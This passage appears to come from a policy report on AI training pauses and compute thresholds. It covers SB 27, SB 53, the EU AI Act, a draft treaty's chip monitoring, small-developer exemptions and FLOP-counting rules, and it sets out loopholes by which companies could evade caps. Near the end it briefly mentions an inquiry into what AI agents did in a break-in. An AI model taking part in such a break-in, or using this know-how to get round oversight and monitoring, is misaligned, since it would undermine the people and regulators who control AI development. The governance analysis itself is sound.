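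### When governments have stopped work before

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was funding it. An agency head could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

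The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects and eventually allowed 10 to continue. At the University of North Carolina, Ralph Baric was adapting the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test vaccines and drugs on them, and he had to stop. NIH later exempted work of this kind. It also reviewed experiments on a hybrid coronavirus that Baric's group had begun before the pause, and let those continue. In December 2017, case-by-case reviews replaced the pause. Two influenza laboratories won approval under the new system in 2018, about four years after the pause began.

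Nearly half of the affected projects got exemptions, which suggests that the original definition covered a lot of work that officials didn't want to stop. Drafters of an AI pause should expect many exemption requests too and have people ready to handle them on the first day. They would also need a stronger legal tool than withholding government grants, because a startup with private investors has no grant to lose.

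The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer parallel to a half-finished training run. As Scher and colleagues note, it listed by name the warships that each country had to scrap. Some were still under construction. The United States gave up a battleship that was about three-quarters complete and later sank it as a target, but it turned two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Japan insisted that its new battleship *Mutsu* was finished and should be spared, which the Americans and British disputed. The negotiators let Japan keep it, and in return allowed the United States to complete two more battleships and Britain to build two.

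If a pause spares finished models, developers will hurry to finish theirs before it begins. Drafters could discourage this by exempting only training runs that had begun before the negotiations became public. A startup could use its cloud bills and computer logs to prove when a run began.

A training run is also much easier to interrupt than a virus experiment or the construction of a battleship. Training programs regularly save checkpoints, so the startup could stop, wait for a decision and resume with little lost work. It would still have to pay for its chips and staff, and a competitor might release something better in the meantime. Stopping is therefore a reasonable default for a run on course to exceed the ban's threshold. The startup's 38-day run needs only approval, so letting it finish under supervision would be cheaper than stopping it and not much riskier.

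### The same startup in California

Under SB 27, the startup could keep training as before on 1 April 2027, because it falls far short of both the spending and the compute conditions. Mowshowitz expects both SB 27 and its companion, AB 1, to meaningfully restrict only frontier labs.

The startup might even gain from the bill. Lifland and colleagues point out that startups could use the largest developers' models for AI research without a waiting period, and that this work wouldn't count towards those developers' caps. On the day a large company released a new model, the startup could use it to develop better training methods while the company's own researchers were still waiting. The company would then have a reason to pay the startup for the results, and Lifland and colleagues worry about this kind of outsourcing.

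A pause without a numerical threshold would be much harder on the startup. California state senator Jerry McNerney has introduced a bill that would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement technology, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reported in September in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

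The ban on superintelligence would hardly affect a startup with 64 chips, but McNerney's bill might. The startup's engineers may leave an AI agent to run experiments overnight, or use one model's answers to train the next. In both cases AI is helping to build AI, so whether the law covered them would depend on its definitions. A ban on research that no human directs would allow most of the startup's work, but a ban on using AI to improve AI could stop all of it.

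Suppose the law paused training of "advanced" models without defining the term. Nothing the startup could train would be advanced compared with the best models of late 2026, but a small model fine-tuned for mathematics might be advanced compared with GPT-4. The startup's lawyers could reasonably advise it to stop its 38-day run, while a competitor with less cautious lawyers continued a larger one.

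American courts can refuse to enforce a law with penalties if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. But to find out whether a court would agree, the startup would have to risk those penalties or pay for a lawsuit. A large developer could afford to do that, or could ask the regulator for a ruling and give its staff other work while it waited. The startup has one cluster and may have only one important run, so it would probably stop its experiments.

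## Do exemptions for small developers let dangerous work continue?

An exemption for small firms would allow work like the startup's 38-day run, which almost certainly threatened nobody. But if every small firm is exempt, one of them may eventually train the kind of model the pause was meant to prevent. A threshold can stop harmless work or miss dangerous work, and moving it to reduce one error usually increases the other.

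Lowering a compute threshold covers more dangerous training runs, but also more harmless ones. In an invented example, developers plan 550 runs next year. Of the 50 that would use more than 10^25 FLOP, 10 would produce a dangerous model. So would 3 of the 100 runs using between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and 1 of the 400 using between 10^23 and 10^24.

| Ban begins at | Harmless runs stopped | Dangerous runs missed |
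|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 4 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 137 | 1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 536 | 0 |

Lowering the ban's threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP prevents three more dangerous runs and stops 97 more harmless ones, or about 32 harmless runs for each dangerous one. The next step down prevents one more dangerous run and stops another 399 harmless ones. The first step is worth taking only if missing a dangerous run is at least 32 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, and the second only if it is at least 399 times as bad.

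The same reasoning applies to a single run. If p is the chance that it leads to disaster, H the harm that would do and C the cost of stopping a harmless run, a regulator should stop it when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If stopping a harmless run destroys $5 million of value and the worst outcome is a $10 billion cyberattack, the regulator should stop any run with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one. If the worst outcome is instead a $10 trillion loss, which is a low estimate for human extinction, the threshold falls to about 1 in 2 million.

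Mistakes matter less under a reporting law such as SB 53 than under a pause. A false alarm only creates paperwork, and officials who miss a dangerous model may still be able to act when they learn about it. The AI Futures Project points out that judging risks after the event doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible. That is a good reason for a pause to accept many more false alarms than SB 53 does.

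Taken alone, though, this argument could lead a drafter to ban even experiments on a gaming PC, because nobody can tell a run with a 1 in 2 million chance of catastrophe from one with a 1 in 2 billion chance. A ban that stops hundreds of harmless projects for every dangerous one would also lose public support and give many more people a reason to break it.

A second test can sometimes reduce both errors. An exemption for small developers adds one, because coverage then depends on who is training the model as well as how much compute they use. The exemption works as long as small developers can't build dangerous models and large developers can't move their work into the exempt category.

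### How a large company could use the exemptions

Lifland and colleagues worry that SB 27 would let large companies continue their research with smaller models, because its 90-day waiting period covers only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. While a company waited to use a very large new model for research, it could train another with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, for about $23 million in rented chips, and put thousands of copies to work the day it was finished. If research with these smaller models were also exempt from the cap on computing, the bill would have even less effect.

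They recommend removing or revising this exemption. Removing it would make the covered companies wait before using even tiny models, such as those that filter training data. A revised exemption could instead cover any model that is worse at AI research than the company's best model that has completed its waiting period, since the company's researchers would already have a better one.

The billion-dollar spending test has a similar gap, because it counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company might spend $3 billion a year on research but put $2.2 billion of that into smaller models. Only $800 million would count, and the company would escape both the cap and the wait.

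Large companies could also pay exempt startups to do the research for them, as Lifland and colleagues fear. Ten startups that each spent $900 million a year on research would together spend $9 billion a year, and SB 27 would not cover any of them.

Larsen and Dean list the use of outside computing among the loopholes that worry them most in their own plan for a cap. They note that it can happen without explicit deception. A company might buy useful results from its customers and eventually find that much of its research was taking place outside the company.

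### How far behind are the exempt models?

These gaps matter less if the exempt models are much worse than the best ones. In testimony to Congress in 2025, Tim Fist said DeepSeek's most impressive advances were comparable to American models from about eight months earlier. DeepSeek-R1's training compute was less than half of SB 27's threshold. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models able to run on one gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies were four to eight months behind.

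None of this evidence measures small firms directly. DeepSeek has far more chips and researchers than a typical startup, and large companies make many of the models that fit on a gaming card, often by training them on a larger model's answers. A startup training a model from scratch would probably be further behind, but one that fine-tunes the best downloadable model might be barely further behind than that model's developer.

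If a model below 10^25 FLOP trails the frontier by eight months, it would be a poor replacement for a large model that is only 90 days old, so SB 27's exemption would do little harm with a short waiting period. With a nine-month wait, the smaller model would be at least as good as anything else the company could use, and the waiting period would achieve almost nothing. The leading companies have better methods than most, so their own small models may trail by much less than eight months. That supports Lifland and colleagues' concern, and it means legislators can't fix the bill just by choosing a longer wait.

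The gap also limits how long a pause can safely exempt other developers. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if only the leaders stopped. Small firms might take longer, but those building on Chinese models would benefit from China's progress. An exemption that is safe when a pause begins may therefore become dangerous within about a year.

### Must a safe limit reach ordinary developers?

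In August 2023, a new American advocacy group published *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, which said governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. The group wanted a licensing authority for "frontier AI" and said its proposals wouldn't impede the vast majority of AI developers. A model could meet its definition of frontier AI in any of several ways, including training on a trillion tokens or scoring 70% on MMLU.

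Readers of the same announcement on the forum LessWrong quickly objected. One listed Llama, Falcon, Qwen, StarCoder and several other model families, and said the definition would cover nearly every language model from the previous six months. Another thought 70% was extremely low, because the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 scored about that and was very far from posing a risk of catastrophe. The group had defended its claim partly by pointing out that most AI developers don't work on large language models. That was true, but it didn't help the many volunteers and small laboratories who did.

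Thomas Larsen, the group's chief executive, who later wrote the plan for a research cap with Dean, said the definition was meant to give the authority legal power over any model that might be catastrophically risky. He had set the MMLU threshold just above the 68.9% scored by Llama 2, then the best open model, because anyone could already use it. The Center dropped the token test and said it would exempt existing open models. It also planned a fast-track exemption for models that met the definition but clearly weren't dangerous, and later a lower tier that would have to report but wouldn't need a licence.

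One reader thought the definition probably had to be broad, and that the Center should admit it. If training more powerful models became dangerous, the rules would have to reach many of the developers able to train them. Suppose training with 10^27 FLOP was dangerous with 2023 methods. If methods doubled in efficiency every year, developers could get the same result with about 10^24 FLOP by 2033, because 2^10 is about a thousand. The reader suggested publishing a threshold that falls on a known schedule, for example by half each year.

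This argument has since become stronger. The thousandfold drop could take as little as three years instead of ten, based on the estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier. At that rate, a limit that covered only a few companies in 2023 would already have to cover many startups to keep the same models from being built.

The fast-track exemption doesn't refute this, because it changes what the law requires of small developers, not how many it covers. It could still spare most of them a serious burden. The Center's 2024 bill, which Mowshowitz analysed, would not have regulated models below 10^24 FLOP. Developers above that level would have had to register their training plans, test the model every month and stop if it scored 80% on certain benchmarks. Models of high concern would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment.

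A developer on the fast track would fill in a form of less than two pages. The bill listed self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting and image generators among the systems that should qualify. Mowshowitz thought the decision should depend mostly on what the underlying model could do and not on how its developer planned to use it, since someone might ask for approval to build a harmless product and end up with a powerful general model. So the fast track would work well for a developer of weather forecasting systems, but a startup training a general language model would still have to prove that the model wasn't dangerous.

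### Paperwork and lost work

Much of the opposition to AI rules concerns the cost of complying with them. In *Who Regulates AI*, Andreessen Horowitz warns that a patchwork of state laws could make it harder for startups to keep up with larger companies. When the California State Assembly considered SB 53, a committee added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The final law raised it to $500 million.

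Official cost estimates exist for another kind of AI rule, the EU's AI Act. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. For a system worth €170,000, the total would be 5% to 9% of its value. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The higher setup cost would be 4% of annual revenue for a firm that earns €8 million and less than 0.002% for one that earns €20 billion.

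These forecasts predate the law and don't cover the tests a frontier developer would need, such as having biologists check whether a model can help someone make a weapon. But they show why flat requirements are harder on small firms, since setting up the system costs much the same however many products a company sells.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside technology suppliers as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018. A week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly benefiting Google and Facebook. Most of the overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

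Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Some of the lost apps may have depended on collecting data that users would rather have kept private, so losing them may not have been entirely harmful.

The GDPR applies to small firms as well as large ones, so in this respect it is closer to the draft treaties than to SB 27. It also harmed some small suppliers, because websites could reduce their own legal risk by dropping them. An AI startup could lose customers in a similar way even if a pause exempted it. A hospital's lawyers, for example, might prefer a famous company's model to one whose exemption they would have to check.

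Waiving fees or shortening forms does not reduce the cost of being forbidden to train. If the startup with 64 chips had 20 employees who each cost $200,000 a year, a 90-day stop would cost it about $315,000 in idle chips and nearly $1 million in pay. With $5 million in the bank, it would lose a quarter of its money while producing nothing, and investors might refuse to replace that money without knowing when training could resume. A large company could move its staff and chips to serving customers during the stop.

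A reporting law can reasonably cover more small developers than a pause can. Governments could pay for much of the paperwork or run the tests themselves. Compensating every startup whose work they had banned would cost far more, and people would still go without the products those startups would have made.

### Would a pause protect the leading companies?

In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (September 2026) reported that critics worry a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up. The leaders would keep models that took years to build, and depending on the rule, nobody else might be allowed to match them.

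A uniform ban on large training runs would protect the companies that already lead. If a government banned new runs above 10^25 FLOP, companies that had already trained models with 10^27 could go on selling them, while even a well-funded newcomer with good engineers would have to compete using a hundredth of the compute. Better methods would eventually narrow the gap, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into those methods, so the leading companies could keep their advantage for decades.

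AI companies don't compete on equal terms even without a pause. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, argues that the costs of AI development and the way companies obtain chips and other inputs already give established technology companies a clear advantage. Chilson (2025) told Congress that it could best expand competition by removing old regulatory barriers and avoiding new ones. This may help a startup that builds products with other companies' models, but it would do much less for one that wants to train a frontier model, because the main barrier there is the price of the chips.

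One reply to the critics is that the leading companies would lose most of their expected growth. They are spending billions of dollars on computing to sell much better models later. If they can't build those models, they are left with products that customers may soon treat as interchangeable and data centres built for a larger market. That would hurt them badly, but they could still gain compared with smaller rivals, who would have nothing comparable to sell.

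SB 27 mostly avoids protecting incumbents because it slows the leaders and lets everyone else carry on. Mowshowitz argues that the California bills would disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though he expects people to accuse the companies of regulatory capture. A startup at 10^24 FLOP could train a model ten times as large the following year without its engineers having to wait or limit their research. The charge of protecting incumbents is therefore much stronger against a uniform ban than against a cap that applies only to the largest companies. But a uniform ban also leaves fewer places for dangerous research to move to.

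Governments could reduce the leaders' advantage under a ban by making them share access to their existing models. They could require a company to sell access to every lawful customer on the same terms, including startups that compete with its own products. The AI Futures Project's rule that 70% of computing must serve outside customers would help by increasing the supply of access and probably lowering its price. Giving competitors copies of the weights would reduce the advantage more, but each copy could be stolen, and the government would find it harder to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

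The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed requiring companies to release a model to the public before using it for their own AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, understands the aim but fears the incentives would be too perverse. For instance, a company in a hurry might release a model before testing it properly so that its researchers could start using it. SB 27's waiting period gives customers earlier access without rewarding a hasty release, because the wait starts when the weights last changed.

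### How to write a better exemption

Tiered thresholds are the most useful remedy if they separate the duty to report from the ban on training. A law could require a one-page notice at 10^23 FLOP and tests at 10^24, and restrict training only above a higher limit or after a worrying test result. Officials would then learn about small developers' work without stopping it. They would also have a better idea of how many dangerous models a lower limit on training would prevent, a number we assumed in the example of 550 runs.

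Fast approval needs a deadline as well as a short form. If the authority doesn't object within, say, 10 days, a developer should be able to start a run that uses familiar methods and is below a certain size. The authority would occasionally miss something, so it should keep the power to stop the run later. Larger runs should need explicit approval, because otherwise a busy office might approve a dangerous project just by missing the deadline.

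The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have judged permit applicants partly on their resources and reputation. Mowshowitz warned that officials could use such criteria to lock out newcomers, who have little of either. The Center's *Model Legislation* (2025) would instead base permits on independent private audits. That could make permit decisions less arbitrary, but a small developer would probably need help paying for the audit.

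Public computing could help startups and universities afford supervised research. SB 53 set up a consortium to design a state-backed cluster called CalCompute, and the consortium's plan is due by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Cheaper computing alone wouldn't help a developer who isn't allowed to train, but a public cluster could also have inspectors on site. A government could then approve runs there more quickly, or allow larger ones than it would in a private office. Developers would need a guarantee that the inspectors wouldn't pass their code to competitors.

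A law could make the original developer responsible when a startup makes small changes to an existing model. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that California's vetoed bill did this for fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, so a startup that spent $10,000 would have had little to fear. But companies may stop offering downloadable models if they are responsible for what thousands of strangers do with them.

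To stop large companies from outsourcing their research, a law could count as a covered company's own any AI research that it pays for, directs or has a special right to use. The AI Futures Project's ban on buying AI-generated data would not stop a company from buying a training method or a piece of code from a startup. Larsen and Dean would have companies state in their public reports that they aren't using outside computing to get around the limits. Regulators could then punish false statements. They would also need to examine takeovers, because a company that couldn't buy a startup's results might buy the startup instead. None of these rules can stop a company from reading a paper that an independent startup has published.

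Exemptions should also phase out gradually as a developer grows. If a 15% cap on research's share of computing took full effect at $1 billion in annual research spending, a startup that uses 80% of its computing for research would have to cut its research computing by four fifths when its spending rose from $990 million to $1.01 billion. Its managers would have a strong reason to stay just below the limit. A cap that started at 60% and fell to 15% as annual research spending rose from $1 billion to $5 billion would remove most of that incentive.

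An exemption should depend on what a developer's models can do as well as how much it spends. If a ten-person firm trains a model that can do AI research as well as the ones that led to the pause, it should lose its exemption however little it earns or spends. The government would have to pay to test exempt developers' models, since a firm that small couldn't afford to, and would have to test more often as those models caught up with the ones the leading developers had stopped improving.

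## Who counts the compute, and who can change the number?

A law with tiers at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP works only if developers and officials calculate the same total for the same project. Their totals could easily differ by a factor of five, because developers do a lot of computing around the final training run and each rule counts a different part of it. Officials can also make a limit stricter or looser without changing the number, by changing which computing developers must count.

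MIRI concedes that counting FLOP still involves technical ambiguities, and refers readers to 2025 papers by Casper and colleagues and by Pistillo and Villalobos. For the AI Act, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle many of the disputed items. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

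### One project, six totals

Take an invented company that trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens, which uses 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning adds 6 × 10^23. Some of the training text is synthetic. A larger model with 500 billion parameters, the teacher, wrote 2.5 trillion tokens, and the company kept the best fifth. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter instead of the 6 needed for training:

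2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The company also used 3 × 10^25 FLOP on failed runs and experiments. This is plausible because Denain and Wu attribute only a small share of research computing to final runs. Training the teacher model had taken 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
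| Both, plus writing the synthetic text that the company kept | 8.9 × 10^24 | No |
| Both, plus writing all the synthetic text (the Commission's rule) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The Commission's total, plus failed runs and experiments | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The Commission's total, plus training the teacher | 5.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The company crosses the Commission's threshold because the Commission counts the compute used to generate text that the company then discarded. The Commission reasons that the company had to generate all of the text to find the best fifth. If the synthetic text were publicly accessible, the Commission wouldn't count the compute used to generate it, because it may be impossible to distinguish such text from other public data. The total for the same model would then be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

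The Commission also leaves out computing that improved the model only through what the engineers learned from it. That covers exploratory research, and presumably an abandoned training run too, unless the company reuses its weights. Safety tests don't count either, which is sensible, since a company near the limit would otherwise have a reason to test less. These exclusions let a small firm experiment without moving closer to the limit. They also leave out nearly three quarters of the computing in our example (before counting the teacher model), so a pause meant to slow research would need a different measure.

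Counting methods differ most on distillation. The Commission counts the compute a teacher model uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Aguirre would count both. In a law-firm note from before the veto of SB 1047, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned pointed out that a company could train a large teacher, keep it out of the EU and sell only the distilled model there, though officials could still classify that model on other grounds.

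Developers can also merge models by combining their weights, which takes very little computing. The Commission adds together the compute used to train each of the original models. A firm that averaged the weights of two downloaded models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would therefore have a model counted at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP without having trained anything. Harned describes a method that is harder to classify. Researchers had six open models pass their answers to one another, and the group beat GPT-4o on one benchmark. The models' weights stayed separate, so it's unclear whether a regulator should add up the compute used to train all six.

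A developer has to keep adding to its compute count after it releases a model, because the Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as work on the same model. A company that released a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold through later updates.

### Number formats and honest estimates

Chips can do arithmetic on 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Fewer bits make each number less exact, but a chip such as the H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation once, whatever the format. Scher and colleagues use a stricter rule, taking the higher of the plain count and the equivalent in 16-bit operations.

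Suppose our company did its pre-training and fine-tuning, 8.4 × 10^24 operations, with 32-bit numbers. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, as the draft treaty's formula for chip speed implies, Scher and colleagues would count 1.7 × 10^25. The Commission would still count 8.4 × 10^24. With 8-bit numbers, the 16-bit equivalent would be only 4.2 × 10^24, so Scher and colleagues would use the plain count of 8.4 × 10^24. A developer therefore couldn't halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

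The rule still affects small firms that use 8-bit numbers. The startup with 64 H100s would reach the draft treaty's approval threshold in about 2.3 days instead of 4.6 if it used them and kept its chips equally busy. California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", as quoted in Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025), so a developer can't argue that whole-number arithmetic is exempt.

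Developers in the EU may estimate their total from the model's design, using the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, or from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

The hardware method depends heavily on utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 H100-hours, which the Commission converted to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. At 25%, the middle of Denain and Wu's range, the same hours would give half as much. Chip records also include calculations repeated to save memory, which the Commission doesn't require developers to count.

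The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. Our company could have predicted 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and ended up using 1.1 × 10^25. It would have to make that estimate before its main run, record its assumptions and track the total during training. Once it knew it would cross 10^25, it would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

### The one-third rule

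Most small firms modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's separate test for these firms, a firm takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Because compute rises with parameters times tokens, this roughly means training the model on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. A fixed limit would have been stricter for large models, which need more compute to train on the same amount of text.

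A startup that downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to use another 10^25 FLOP to reach the threshold, which would cost about $25 million. The 10^23 FLOP fine-tuning run in the earlier comparison of four developers is a hundredth of that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high enough to exempt most fine-tuning. The guidelines present it as mainly a rule for the future, when firms may spend more on modifying models.

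The threshold can be much lower when a firm can't find or estimate the original model's training compute. The Commission then uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. If the developer of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens published those figures, the startup with 64 chips could modify the model for about 110 days before taking on any duties. If the startup couldn't estimate the compute, it would have only 15 days. Small firms therefore have a reason to prefer base models with published training details.

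A firm whose modification crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification and the new data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the firm takes on the extra duties for such models.

### Who checks the total

In the EU, developers report their own models to the Commission. If a developer fails to do so, the Commission can fine it and classify the model on its own initiative. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models, and that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, about two per staff member. The staff can't examine them all closely, so they will have to choose which reports to question.

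Outside auditors could do more of the work of counting compute. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) reports that California legislators passed SB 813 to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Stan also reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of tokens METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Checking a compute total should cost far less than investigating what a group of AI agents did. But an auditor who needs the company's money or computers isn't fully independent, and a startup couldn't fund an inquiry on that scale.

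A more basic problem with SB 27, as Lifland and colleagues point out, is that the regulator would have no power to audit the companies' reports in the 18 months between the start of the cap and the first independent checks in October 2028. They forecast that AI could take over AI research before those checks begin.

They also criticise the bill for letting each developer choose how to measure its computing. A developer can lower its reported research share by choosing a favourable method or by changing which chips do the research. Developers with a wider mix of chips have more room to do this, which is unfair to the others. California could fix much of the problem by prescribing one method and requiring developers to keep the underlying records from the first day. An auditor who arrived in October 2028 could then also check the earlier months.

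Cloud providers can check part of a self-report against their rental records. If the startup rented 64 H100s for 46 days, it can't have done more than about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic, even at full speed. The provider couldn't tell from those records how busy the chips were, whether they were training a model or serving customers, or what the startup had rented elsewhere. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down those customers' computing, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

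Laws can also make the owners of very large clusters report them. Biden's executive order covered single data centres capable of 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. Harned notes that researchers were already learning to train models across separate sites, which weakens a rule that covers only single data centres. SB 1047 used the same speed threshold but didn't require all the chips to be in one data centre.

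The draft treaty relies on tracking chips. Each government would give the technical body a register of its clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Scher and colleagues would eventually like chips to report how their owners are using them, but they think secure versions are probably two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need physical access.

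A small firm could become subject to monitoring with one purchase. Two servers with eight H100s each are within the limit of 16, but a third in the same building would put all 24 under monitoring. A single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would exceed the limit.

Below the limit, the treaty would depend largely on honest reporting, given MIRI's doubts about monitoring clusters of 16 chips. Sales records might reveal someone who bought all 16 at once, but they reveal less about chips bought second-hand or a few at a time. Inspectors would know far less about firms that didn't declare their chips than about those that did.

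### How officials can move a limit

Any fixed limit needs revising as training methods improve, and the proposals give that job to very different people. The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers in an existing law. The change doesn't require a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object to it. The Commission is supposed to use this power when better algorithms or hardware mean the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art.

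Small firms have more reason to watch a lower threshold. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The developer then has to document the model. This threshold is in the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act, so the Commission can change it without a delegated act.

The Commission has already changed the threshold once. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft guidelines, which suggested 10^22 FLOP, with the final version of July 2025, which raised the figure to 10^23. The Commission explains that its examples of smaller models came from universities and non-profit groups that trained them only for research, and that it didn't consider these representative of the models the law should cover. The startup's 7-billion-parameter model, at 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, would have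 been above the draft threshold but is below the final one, so any money the startup had spent on compliance that spring would have been wasted. If the Commission later lowered the threshold, a firm halfway through a project could suddenly need documents it hadn't kept.

California's procedure is slower. The state's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year and recommends changes to the legislature, which has to pass a bill to make them. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can determine earlier and more simply if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These aims favour a narrow count, because an outsider can check the chip-hours of one large run much more easily than every discarded batch of synthetic text. The wider count, however, gives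 a better picture of what went into the model.

A firm can follow a California bill through the legislature and usually has months to prepare, but it can't assume that the threshold will only rise. SB 53 became law in September 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and AB 1, introduced 14 months later, would lower it to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz. A company planning a $50 million training run is exempt now but would be covered under AB 1. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI policy across the United States and abroad, so other states might copy a lower threshold.

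The legislature considered giving up some of this control in 2024. Amendments to SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027. SB 27 would go further by letting officials adjust its limits every quarter, but only for the largest developers.

The draft treaty allows the fastest changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately alter the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. This speed makes sense because the treaty might have to respond to a sudden discovery, and negotiating a change could take far longer than a training run.

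So written approval doesn't guarantee that the startup can finish its run without interruption. Suppose the head of the technical body lowered the ban's threshold to 5 × 10^22 FLOP ten days into the startup's 38-day run. The draft makes no exception for runs under way, so the startup would presumably have to stop. If the council then rejected the change, the startup could resume after 30 days, having spent about $105,000 on idle chips and $330,000 on pay. The draft also doesn't prevent the head from issuing the same order again.

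Most revisions so far have come through ordinary politics. New York replaced its spending test with a revenue test before its law took effect, and the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order disappeared when the order was revoked. EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). A developer therefore has to allow for new laws and elections as well as official review procedures.

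Drafters could remove some of this uncertainty by fixing the limit and the counting method for each run on the day it starts. Officials would still need the power to stop a dangerous run, but they could pay a small developer's costs if they stopped a run that had followed the rules and turned out to be harmless.
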